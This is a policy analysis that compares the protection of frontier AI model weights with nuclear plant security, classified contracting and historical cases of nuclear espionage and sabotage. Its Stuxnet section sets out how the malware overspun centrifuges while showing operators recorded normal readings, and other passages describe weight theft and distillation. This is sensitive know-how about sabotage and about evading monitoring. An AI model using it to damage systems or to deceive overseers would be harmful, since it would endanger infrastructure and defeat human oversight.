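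The NRC requires owners to prepare for the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Private guards can't legally use the most powerful weapons, so the NRC thinks it would be unreasonable to make owners prepare for an attacker whom only those weapons could stop. Critics suspected that the real limit was cost. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, though it may consider cost when deciding how owners should comply. Even so, a limit based on what guards can do doesn't show that the people living nearby are safe enough. Their safety also depends on the police and the armed forces.

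### Where the owner's duty ends

A separate rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts owners from building in protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". It dates from when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exemption in the 2026 rules for new kinds of reactor.

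The design basis threat rule and the 1967 rule seem to conflict if a foreign government sends a small team of saboteurs. The NRC explained in 2007 that the design basis threat depends on what the attackers can do, whoever sent them. The possibility that intruders work for a foreign state therefore doesn't excuse an owner from securing its site. The 1967 rule was mainly meant for attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out.

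Several people asked the NRC to state exactly where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred owners and authorities to plan their response together. It expects guards to keep resisting even a force they can't defeat.

For example, the owner of a US nuclear plant doesn't have to stop an attack by aircraft, but it does have to limit the damage. After 2001, campaigners petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make owners build shields that could stop a jumbo jet. The NRC thought airport and airline security offered the best protection, and it left aircraft out of the design basis threat, which defines the attacks that owners must defend against. But it did order owners to plan how they would keep the reactor and its used fuel cool after a large fire or explosion.

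A similar rule for AI could require a developer to keep a recent checkpoint at another site and to show that it could resume training from that copy. The rule would not require the developer to be able to shoot down missiles.

### Who pays for the guards

Plant owners pay for their own guards, barriers and drills, while taxpayers pay for the police and armed forces. That division could change under rules the NRC proposed in June 2026, which would drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site and halve the number of tactical drills to two a year. Owners could also rely on the police for some or all of the armed response, although relying on outside forces alone would need the NRC's approval. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes drug-testing rules, would save $561 million over 30 years in today's money, including $557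 million for the industry.

The NRC (2026) presented the changes as an update to rules that reflected old threats and technologies. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, said the aim was simply to save owners money. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he warned that police may be busy with other emergencies and may lack the training to fight terrorists. If owners dismiss guards and rely on the police, the public will pay some of the cost.

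The proposal was apparently not final in October, when the NRC completed a different rule. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the October rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the president's order to overhaul nuclear regulation.

### What contractors accept in return for secret work

A company that wants classified government work must first get a security clearance for its facility. It must then follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which covers classified information that a contractor receives or develops. Employees need clearances too, and may see only the classified information their work requires. The company must also run a programme to detect insider threats and inspect itself every year, according to *ISL 2026-01* (2026) from the Defense Counterintelligence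 and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most of these contractors.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, foreign ownership matters if a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that might expose classified information or harm classified work. A small, passive investor may well be acceptable. For stronger foreign control, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) described agreements in which the owner gives up most of its ownership rights to US citizens approved by the government. The current manual still includes two such arrangements, proxy agreements and voting trusts.

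Contractors can usually include their security costs in the price of the work, so the government pays for much of their security. A contractor that fails an inspection can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work. The government therefore has much more influence over contractors than over companies that sell mainly to the public.

Inspections are less frequent than the rules suggest. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out about 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. At that rate, the average facility would be reviewed about every 2.7 years, although defence department guidance sets a general baseline of 12 or 18 months. Some facilities hold no classified material on site and may need less attention. The agency recorded 815 security violations that year, including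 cases in which classified information ended up on unclassified systems.

### The security duties AI developers have

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American developers that offer them in Europe, to give both the models and their physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The act doesn't define "adequate". Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign agree to name the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect.

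The code sets no fixed level of protection against foreign intelligence services. How strictly the European Commission interprets the code's part about insiders will also matter a lot, since Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover sophisticated insiders.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which follows California's approach, takes effect in January 2027.

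In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

| Rule | Security it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models and their physical infrastructure, against attackers the company names | The European Commission, which can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
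| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights, against insiders and outsiders | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation; the law requires no independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office within the state's financial regulator |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with no binding level of security | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |

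None of these rules describes an attacker as precisely as the design basis threat does, or requires the government to stage a mock attack. The European rules come closest, because officials can compare a company's protection with the goal the company set. A company that sets an easy goal can pass more easily, unless the Commission rejects the goal.

California's fines are small for companies that spend billions on compute, but publishing the frameworks may matter more. Customers, investors and journalists can read what a developer has promised, and the attorney general can act if the developer doesn't follow its framework.

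### What the US government supplies

Prosecution is the most visible form of government help, but in the cases of Linwei Ding and the OpenAI engineer it came only after the damage. To warn companies earlier, the FBI has increased its contact with data-centre operators about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Operators in one threat-sharing industry group were meeting regularly with the bureau's Northern Virginia office. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was much less help that spring. It had planned to study how a data-centre failure could spread to services such as healthcare, but the work stopped during a partial government shutdown. The head of the industry group said CISA had been largely silent since.

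A 2015 law protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats with the government and each other. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged Congress to renew the law before it expired. It also recommended designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more government intelligence and quicker help after an attack without making their research secret.

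The government has been slower to set requirements. NIST is working on guidance for AI data centres, but in April 2026 the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security rules for them, so owners were still setting their own. IAPS suggests that the government start by requiring companies to meet a security standard before they can sell to it or export AI chips. IAPS also wants the Department of Homeland Security to include AI data centres in a planned rule on reporting cyber incidents.

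Drones are the clearest example of a threat that owners must leave to the state, since US law lets only certain government bodies disable one in flight. After the Iranian strikes on AWS, Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres could do very little about a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Nuclear plants can't do much about one either, but a rule exempts their owners from having to defend against such an attack. The owners have also agreed plans with local police. A data-centre owner can seek similar arrangements, though no federal rule requires it to.

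### Should the government take control of advanced AI?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He argued that start-ups cannot protect the most powerful models from China's intelligence services and that the US government would have to run the final stage of development. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme would rely on long-term contracts with private companies, so the state would not have to own them.

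There are two good arguments for this side. The government would consider the harm a theft would do to the whole country, which a private developer has little reason to do. It also has intelligence, vetting and armed protection that no company can buy.

Opponents question whether the government would do better. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2024 against merging Western developers into a single project, mainly because whoever controlled the project would have too much power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that an openly declared national project could provoke rivals to sabotage it.

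The NRC had a more practical reason for opposing government guards at nuclear plants. The guards would answer to different bosses from the staff who run the reactor, and confusion over who was in charge could make the plant less safe during an attack. Government security officers inside a private AI developer could cause the same problem. If they saw signs of a theft and wanted to disconnect a cluster during a training run, they and the engineers would need to know in advance who would decide.

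Closer ties with government can also make the consequences of an attack more serious. Los Alamos, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. CSIS points out that a spy who only wanted commercial AI secrets there could appear to be studying nuclear systems, and that the United States might retaliate much more strongly. This could deter some spies, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

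The US government can classify information without owning it, but under the main executive order on secrecy, it must own, produce or control the information. To classify a training method that a company developed with its own money, officials would normally need a contract that gave the government control over the work, or a new law. Classification would bring stricter vetting and criminal penalties for leaks. But outside safety researchers without clearances could no longer examine the work, and many foreign employees would have to stop working on it.

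The case for government control is strongest for a few unreleased models that could automate AI research, because a thief would gain the most from them and no customers need access yet. The case is weak for a developer's ordinary products, and a government that struggles to inspect its existing contractors on time has not shown that it could run a whole industry securely.

### Would either model work for an AI developer?

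AI regulators could copy much of the nuclear system: they could describe the attackers developers must prepare for, approve each developer's security plan, stage realistic attacks to test it, and require developers to limit the damage from attacks they can't stop. RAND's security levels already give a rough description of attackers, and a regulator could keep the details secret, as the NRC does.

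The exemption for attacks by enemy states would have to be much narrower for AI developers. It makes sense for missiles, because the armed forces can defend a private building and the owner legally can't. But it would make little sense for theft, since foreign intelligence services are among the attackers most likely to want a developer's weights, and the armed forces can't intervene in a theft that nobody notices. The legal reason for the exemption also wouldn't apply, because developers are free to use strong encryption and isolated networks, while nuclear guards can't buy military weapons.

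A duty to stop every state operation would still be unfair, because it may be impossible to meet. Regulators could instead require developers to protect their most dangerous models against the standard operations of leading states (roughly SL4). The government could pay for some of the protection beyond that, since the public would get most of the benefit.

The contractor model suits part of a company better than the whole. A developer could put a cleared team in a separate building to do government work while the rest of the company carried on as usual. It could not easily put its main model there, because frontier developers employ many non-citizens, who normally can't get a full US clearance. Some foreign researchers will also have invented the methods the government wanted to protect, and will still know those methods after they lose access.

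Both models also assume that the work happens mostly where the government can inspect it. A US regulator can't send inspectors into a data centre in Abu Dhabi without permission, but it can make inspections a condition of exporting the chips, as long as the buyer has no good alternative supplier. The European Union can impose duties on an American developer as a condition of access to its customers, but this doesn't give it guards or police at the developer's sites.

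Close supervision would be affordable because there are few frontier developers. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in 2025, or about $13,000 per cleared facility. A regulator responsible for 50 AI sites could spend a hundred times as much per site for about $65 million a year.

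## Historical cases: secrecy and spying in nuclear programmes

People who want much stricter secrecy at AI developers often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its managers imposed secrecy that no company could match today, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the bomb.

### Closed between sites, open inside Los Alamos

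General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, was the only person who knew all of it. He told workers only what their jobs required and forbade them to discuss their work except with approved supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the US Nuclear Museum.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the exception. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world but insisted on free discussion inside. Groves had planned to put the scientists in uniform but backed down because many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected.

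By June 1943 researchers at Los Alamos could read any document that would help them work more effectively. Groves complained that they discussed too much of the overall project at their weekly colloquium, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. The two men agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, though the laboratory needed both.

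The laboratory had strict outer defences, with two fences and censors who read the mail. Inside, patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

Groves kept the work going rather than wait for better security. When security officers objected to Oppenheimer, who had close communist friends and relatives, Groves ordered them to clear him because the project needed him. The hardening inequality would predict this, because the project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead of them, and a developer without a lead has nothing to protect by pausing.

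### What secrecy cost, according to Szilard

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped to develop the first reactor, thought that compartmentalisation had nearly prevented the United States from getting the bomb. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) set out his complaints for Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. His best example came from Columbia University, where he and Enrico Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey worked on separating the type of uranium that a bomb needs. From autumn 1940, officials stopped such groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements, but they did not realise that separated uranium would allow a small bomb. The British government pointed this out in mid-1941, because a few British physicists could still talk freely to each other.

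By Szilard's own dates, the ban delayed that discovery by less than a year. He also thought freer discussion would have produced better ways of separating uranium, because nobody can tell in advance who will have the next good idea. He acknowledged that he couldn't say what those methods would have been.

In some of his other examples, managers ignored advice. He wrote that the project lost four months on an engineering firm that scientists had considered unsuitable from the start. Secrecy may have made such mistakes harder to correct, because people who know only their own part of a project can't easily challenge a decision about the whole.

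Szilard was hardly a neutral witness. Groves considered him troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Szilard was also too pessimistic, giving the big plutonium reactors and the main uranium separation plant roughly even odds of working, when both did. But his account of what happened at Columbia is specific, and it describes a loss that managers would find hard to notice, because nobody reports an idea that two groups would have had if they had worked together.

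### The spies whom security missed

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, and neither knew that the other was spying. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with a British team of nineteen. Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the laboratory's youngest scientist. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the bomb's design, and Hall's material helped to confirm it.

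The rule that kept technicians out of the colloquium did not exclude either man, though it would have excluded David Greenglass, an army machinist who also spied. Historians did not publicly identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (*Oscar Seborer*, Los Alamos National Laboratory). *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, even though they listened to telephone calls and read letters.

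Vetting missed spies and also raised false suspicions about other scientists. Military intelligence described Fermi as "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard as "very pro-German", and advised against employing either on secret work, according to The New York Review of Books. Fermi was not a fascist, and Szilard was terrified of the Germans. Fuchs, a spy who had been a communist, arrived with a British clearance that the Americans accepted. A frontier developer that relies on a contractor's background checks takes a similar risk.

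A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison in 1950, but the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet messages, but prosecutors never charged him because using the evidence in court would have exposed the codebreaking.

### How much time spying saved the Soviet Union

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme lie between one and three years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had pressed Stalin to start a bomb programme, put the saving at one or two years at most. Flerov had some reason to play down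 the spies' contribution and Dean had little, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote the best-known history of the Soviet programme, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies (*Stalin & the Bomb*, Carnegie Quarterly, 1995). It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by his estimate spying saved about one and a half to just over three years.

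Holloway reasons that Soviet physicists were already good enough to do the work. Two of them had calculated by 1941 that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he explains that the Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they could not have quickly discovered that it undergoes fission spontaneously at a high rate. That property rules out the simplest type of bomb. Fuchs told them about it and described a design that avoided the problem.

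He could not supply the materials, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, but only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the plutonium and enrichment plants and similar places. Most of the rest worked in mining, prospecting or construction. Problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

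Groves may deserve some credit for these difficulties, because he kept people at Los Alamos from learning much about production elsewhere. But Fuchs had worked on enrichment before he arrived, and production plants are hard to build even with good information.

American forecasts provide a rough check on Holloway's dates. In October 1946 US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. The forecasters did not know about Fuchs, so in effect they were estimating how long the work would take without him. But they had very little evidence and may have been lucky.

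Soviet suspicion and secrecy wasted some of what the spies supplied. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick, and the German army was approaching the city. Later the Soviet programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell most colleagues where his ideas came from. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from the British bomb programme, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet designers also had to check Fuchs's description of the bomb themselves because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

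Stolen ideas can also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be misleading. The Soviet leadership showed it to only one of two design groups. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the other group, proposed a different design, which worked in 1953.

These estimates imply that spying shortened the gap between the first American and Soviet tests by between a fifth and just under half. If a theft erased only a third of the six-month lead in the earlier example, the longest worthwhile delay would fall from 2.25 months to less than three weeks.

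### Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory, in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin it at very high speed. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited Urenco's plant without clearance within a week of starting work. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on advanced German centrifuges. A subcontractor's employee therefore had unsupervised access to the German partner's most valuable designs for 16 days.

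Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he was hired, because he kept asking about matters outside his job. In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment work. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that Lubbers dated the requests to 1975 and 1986, whereas Laufer places them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Khan was already in Pakistan using what he had taken, and watching him did not stop him. Waiting can still be sensible, as when OpenAI obtained much better evidence by waiting nine days after finding a hidden recorder.

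The Dutch government opened an investigation in 1979, after a shipment of centrifuge equipment to Pakistan prompted questions abroad. An official inquiry found in 1980 that security at Urenco and FDO had been lax, according to Nuclear Monitor (2004). Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that parliament received a heavily cut version, which left out the centrifuge technology that later turned up in Iran and Libya. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

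Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return, but did not produce enough for a weapon until the mid-1980s. Even with the blueprints, the centrifuges were hard to run. Western officials said in a report reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006) that by about 1985 Pakistan had given up on its first Urenco-derived centrifuge and turned to another. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests are a poor measure of the delay because they were a response to Indian tests that month.

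### Why stolen plans are not enough

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, gives the best-known explanation for such delays. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs only approximate a nuclear explosion, and that knowing when to trust the results takes years of experience. The paper concludes that this skill could fade if designers retired without training successors.

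The table compares four countries that received nuclear knowledge from elsewhere. Three stole or bought it, and the fourth, Britain, gained it through its scientists, who had been partners in the American project.

| Country | What it received | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed bomb design in June 1945 | First test after four years and two months |
| Britain | Its own scientists' experience at Los Alamos | First test in October 1952, almost six years after the decision to build a bomb |
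| Pakistan | Centrifuge blueprints, a list of suppliers and an engineer who had worked with both | Enough enriched uranium for a weapon after about ten years |
| Libya | Centrifuges, parts and weapon drawings from Khan's network, 1997–2003 | No bomb when it abandoned the programme in 2003 |

Libya's failure fits the tacit-knowledge theory, because Libya bought equipment from Khan but had nobody like him in charge. But it was also still waiting for many of the parts. Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Britain had plenty of experienced people and still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

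Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to other weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that a copier needs much of the original maker's experience and industry. Germany matched HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship of 1906, in about three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior, despite extensive Chinese cyber-espionage.

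Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh disputed the argument in the same journal later that year. A stealth fighter is a demanding test, and difficulty with jet engines may be weak evidence about technologies that consist mostly of software. A rival can also gain from a theft without producing an exact copy. The first Soviet bomb worked even though Soviet scientists had never handled plutonium before the project.

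### How far the comparison fits AI

Stolen model weights can be put to use much more easily than a stolen bomb design. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which fit in a single server, have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. A thief with that server and competent engineers might have the model running within days, without anything like the four years of mining uranium and building reactors that the bomb required. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but an intelligence service that wants the model for hacking wouldn't need them.

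Training methods are closer to the nuclear case. A document can list the steps in a training run without explaining how an experienced engineer recognises that the run is going wrong, or chooses which of fifty experiments to repeat at full scale. The thief also needs a large cluster, the nearest equivalent to a supply of plutonium. But Holloway argues that spies helped the Soviet Union because its physicists were good enough to use what they received, and the leading Chinese AI developers are probably at least as well placed to use stolen methods. AI models that can write code and diagnose failed experiments may also supply some of the skill that a thief would otherwise lack.

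Secrecy is harder to maintain at an AI company than in a nuclear weapons programme. Dean thought that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and they couldn't resign and build one for a competitor. AI researchers often change employers, and California law generally prevents companies from forbidding such moves. Researchers who leave aren't allowed to take files, but they keep the judgement they developed in the job. Some methods will therefore reach domestic rivals without any spying, and a foreign state can then get them from whichever rival is least careful.

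Groves also had only one customer, his own government, whereas most frontier developers sell access to the models they are protecting. A competitor can use that access to copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which involves sending the model questions and training another model on its answers.

### The call to lock down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for Manhattan Project-style secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, the essays in which he called for government control of advanced AI. He argued that AI developers' methods mattered even more than their model weights at that stage, and that China could easily steal both. He wanted data centres with no outside connections, researchers working in secure rooms, intensive vetting, strict compartmentalisation and less freedom for staff to leave. He also thought that keeping a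 lead over China would give American developers time to make advanced AI safe.

He accepted that such measures would slow research. A 10% slowdown might hurt one company competing with others, he wrote, but the country would be better off keeping a lead at 90% of full speed than letting China steal everything. This is the conflict between private and national interests that the theory predicts.

The comparison is too favourable to locking down, because it assumes that a thief gets everything without strict secrecy and nothing with it. Los Alamos had censors, fences and vetting, and Fuchs still passed on the design. The theft also removed less than half of the Soviet delay. For the developer with a six-month lead, a 10% slowdown would remain worthwhile for nearly two years if a theft would erase the whole lead, but for little more than six months if a theft would erase a third of it.

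Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and nobody has publicly shown that they did. This is limited reassurance, since the Soviet spy Fuchs was not arrested until more than five years after he arrived at Los Alamos.

Secrecy may have hindered Germany's wartime nuclear programme. In 1940 Szilard, who later attacked compartmentalisation, persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, and their programme relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Some historians think Germany rejected graphite because of its cost, so publication might have changed nothing. The silence also unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear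 physics, correctly inferred a secret project and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. AI developers can keep their methods unpublished without their silence revealing much, because everyone already knows what they are building.

Critics of a lock-down worry most about its effects on research and outside scrutiny. Szilard's experience at Columbia supports the concern about research, which extends to safety research because the person who could spot a flaw may work in another team. On outside scrutiny, Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, argued in TIME in October 2024 that developers should tell the public more about the capabilities and risks of their most advanced systems, and that the law should protect employees who raise concerns. Most of that information would be of little use to a thief. For example, a developer can report that a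 model is good at hacking without explaining how it trained the model.

The arrangement Oppenheimer won at Los Alamos seems a better precedent than Groves's rules for the other sites. A developer could let a small team working on its most dangerous models talk freely among themselves, restrict what leaves the team, and admit a few outside assessors on the same terms. It would have to assume that a spy like Fuchs might be on the team. Monitoring and transfer limits could still stop that person from copying the weights, but would do much less to stop them from passing on what they remembered.

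## Historical cases: sabotage, air strikes and the killing of scientists

Governments have also tried to stop nuclear programmes by wrecking equipment, bombing sites and killing scientists. Most programmes carried on, some after repairing the damage within months. Iraq lost a reactor that was poorly suited to making a bomb, then set up a secret programme that came close to producing one.

### Heavy water at Vemork

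Germany's wartime reactor experiments relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Nearly all of it came from a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. On the night of 27 February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos got into the basement and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. They destroyed about 500 kilograms and escaped without a fight.

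German engineers repaired the cells, and the plant was producing again by the summer. Stronger defences made a second raid much harder, so the Allies turned to bombing. On 16 November more than 140 American aircraft dropped about 700 bombs. Most missed, and the cells in the basement largely survived. The attack killed about 20 Norwegian civilians.

Even so, the bombing led Germany to stop production at Vemork and ship the remaining heavy water home. The shipment had to cross a lake by ferry, where it was much easier to attack than in a guarded basement. On 20 February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry with a time bomb, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians.

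German physicists never had enough heavy water. Their last experiment, in early 1945, used about one and a half tonnes and failed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, though the Allies couldn't be sure of that at the time. The attacks therefore probably delayed a reactor rather than a weapon.

### How close was Osirak to making a bomb?

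On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started running. The attack took less than two minutes. Israeli agents had already damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French factory in 1979, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Israel may also have been behind the murders of three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

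Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the air strike had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The Israelis thought the reactor could produce 8 kilograms a year, enough for a bomb in less than eight months. A bomb would have taken 15 months at the French estimate of 4 kilograms a year, and five years at the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram.

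Reiter doubts that Iraq could have produced a bomb this way. It would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without alerting the French technicians who worked there every day. Diverting plutonium would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

### What Iraq did next

Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used new Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Her study described Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in an article from USC Dornsife. By September 1981, three months after the raid, Iraq had a secret programme with its own staff, ample money and Saddam Hussein's clear backing, she wrote in a passage quoted by Hasan (2012)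 in *Iran Watch*.

Saddam wanted a weapon before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. He did not give them the organisation and money to try until 1981.

Estimates of how much the programme grew differ:

- Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.
- Bob Woodward, the American journalist, wrote of a secret programme involving 5,000 people, in a passage that Hasan also quotes.
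- Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said that an investment of $400 million grew to $10 billion and 7,000 people, in an interview quoted in *Operation Opera*.

By Hamza's figures, spending was 25 times as high, but he may have been comparing the cost of one project with a decade of spending on its replacement. Reiter also notes that Hamza changed his public position on whether inspectors could have caught Iraq cheating. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but all three accounts describe a much larger effort.

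Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. A Carnegie Endowment chapter argues that the strike clearly set Saddam back and that the underground programme moved slowly. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the programme was grossly inefficient, but she found that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

The raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb by less than Barak claimed, because inspections and France's control of the fuel would have made it hard to use the reactor for a bomb anyway. The raid also made foreign governments lose sight of Iraq's work. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that strikes can therefore create a false sense of security.

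The brief also suggests that the result depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has only just started may find rebuilding too expensive or have trouble finding a supplier, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in doing so. Syria is an example of the early stage. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

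### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software, developed mainly by the United States and Israel, that attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how its code worked. The centrifuges were designed to spin about 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet could order them to spin up to 1,410 times a second, close to the speed at which their rotors break, for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it could order them to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes and then return to normal speed.

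During the attacks, operators saw old recordings of normal readings, and managers blamed human error, according to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. At the normal failure rate of up to 10% a year, a plant of that size would have lost up to about 430 in six months. A loss of 1,000 was unusual, but Albright and colleagues could not prove that the Stuxnet malware caused it. They had no confirmation that Natanz used the type of motor controls that Stuxnet targeted, and poor manufacturing could also have caused some of the failures.

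The plant's production of low-enriched uranium still rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, then stayed at the higher rate for months. But Iran needed more raw material for each kilogram it produced, which suggests that the plant was running less efficiently.

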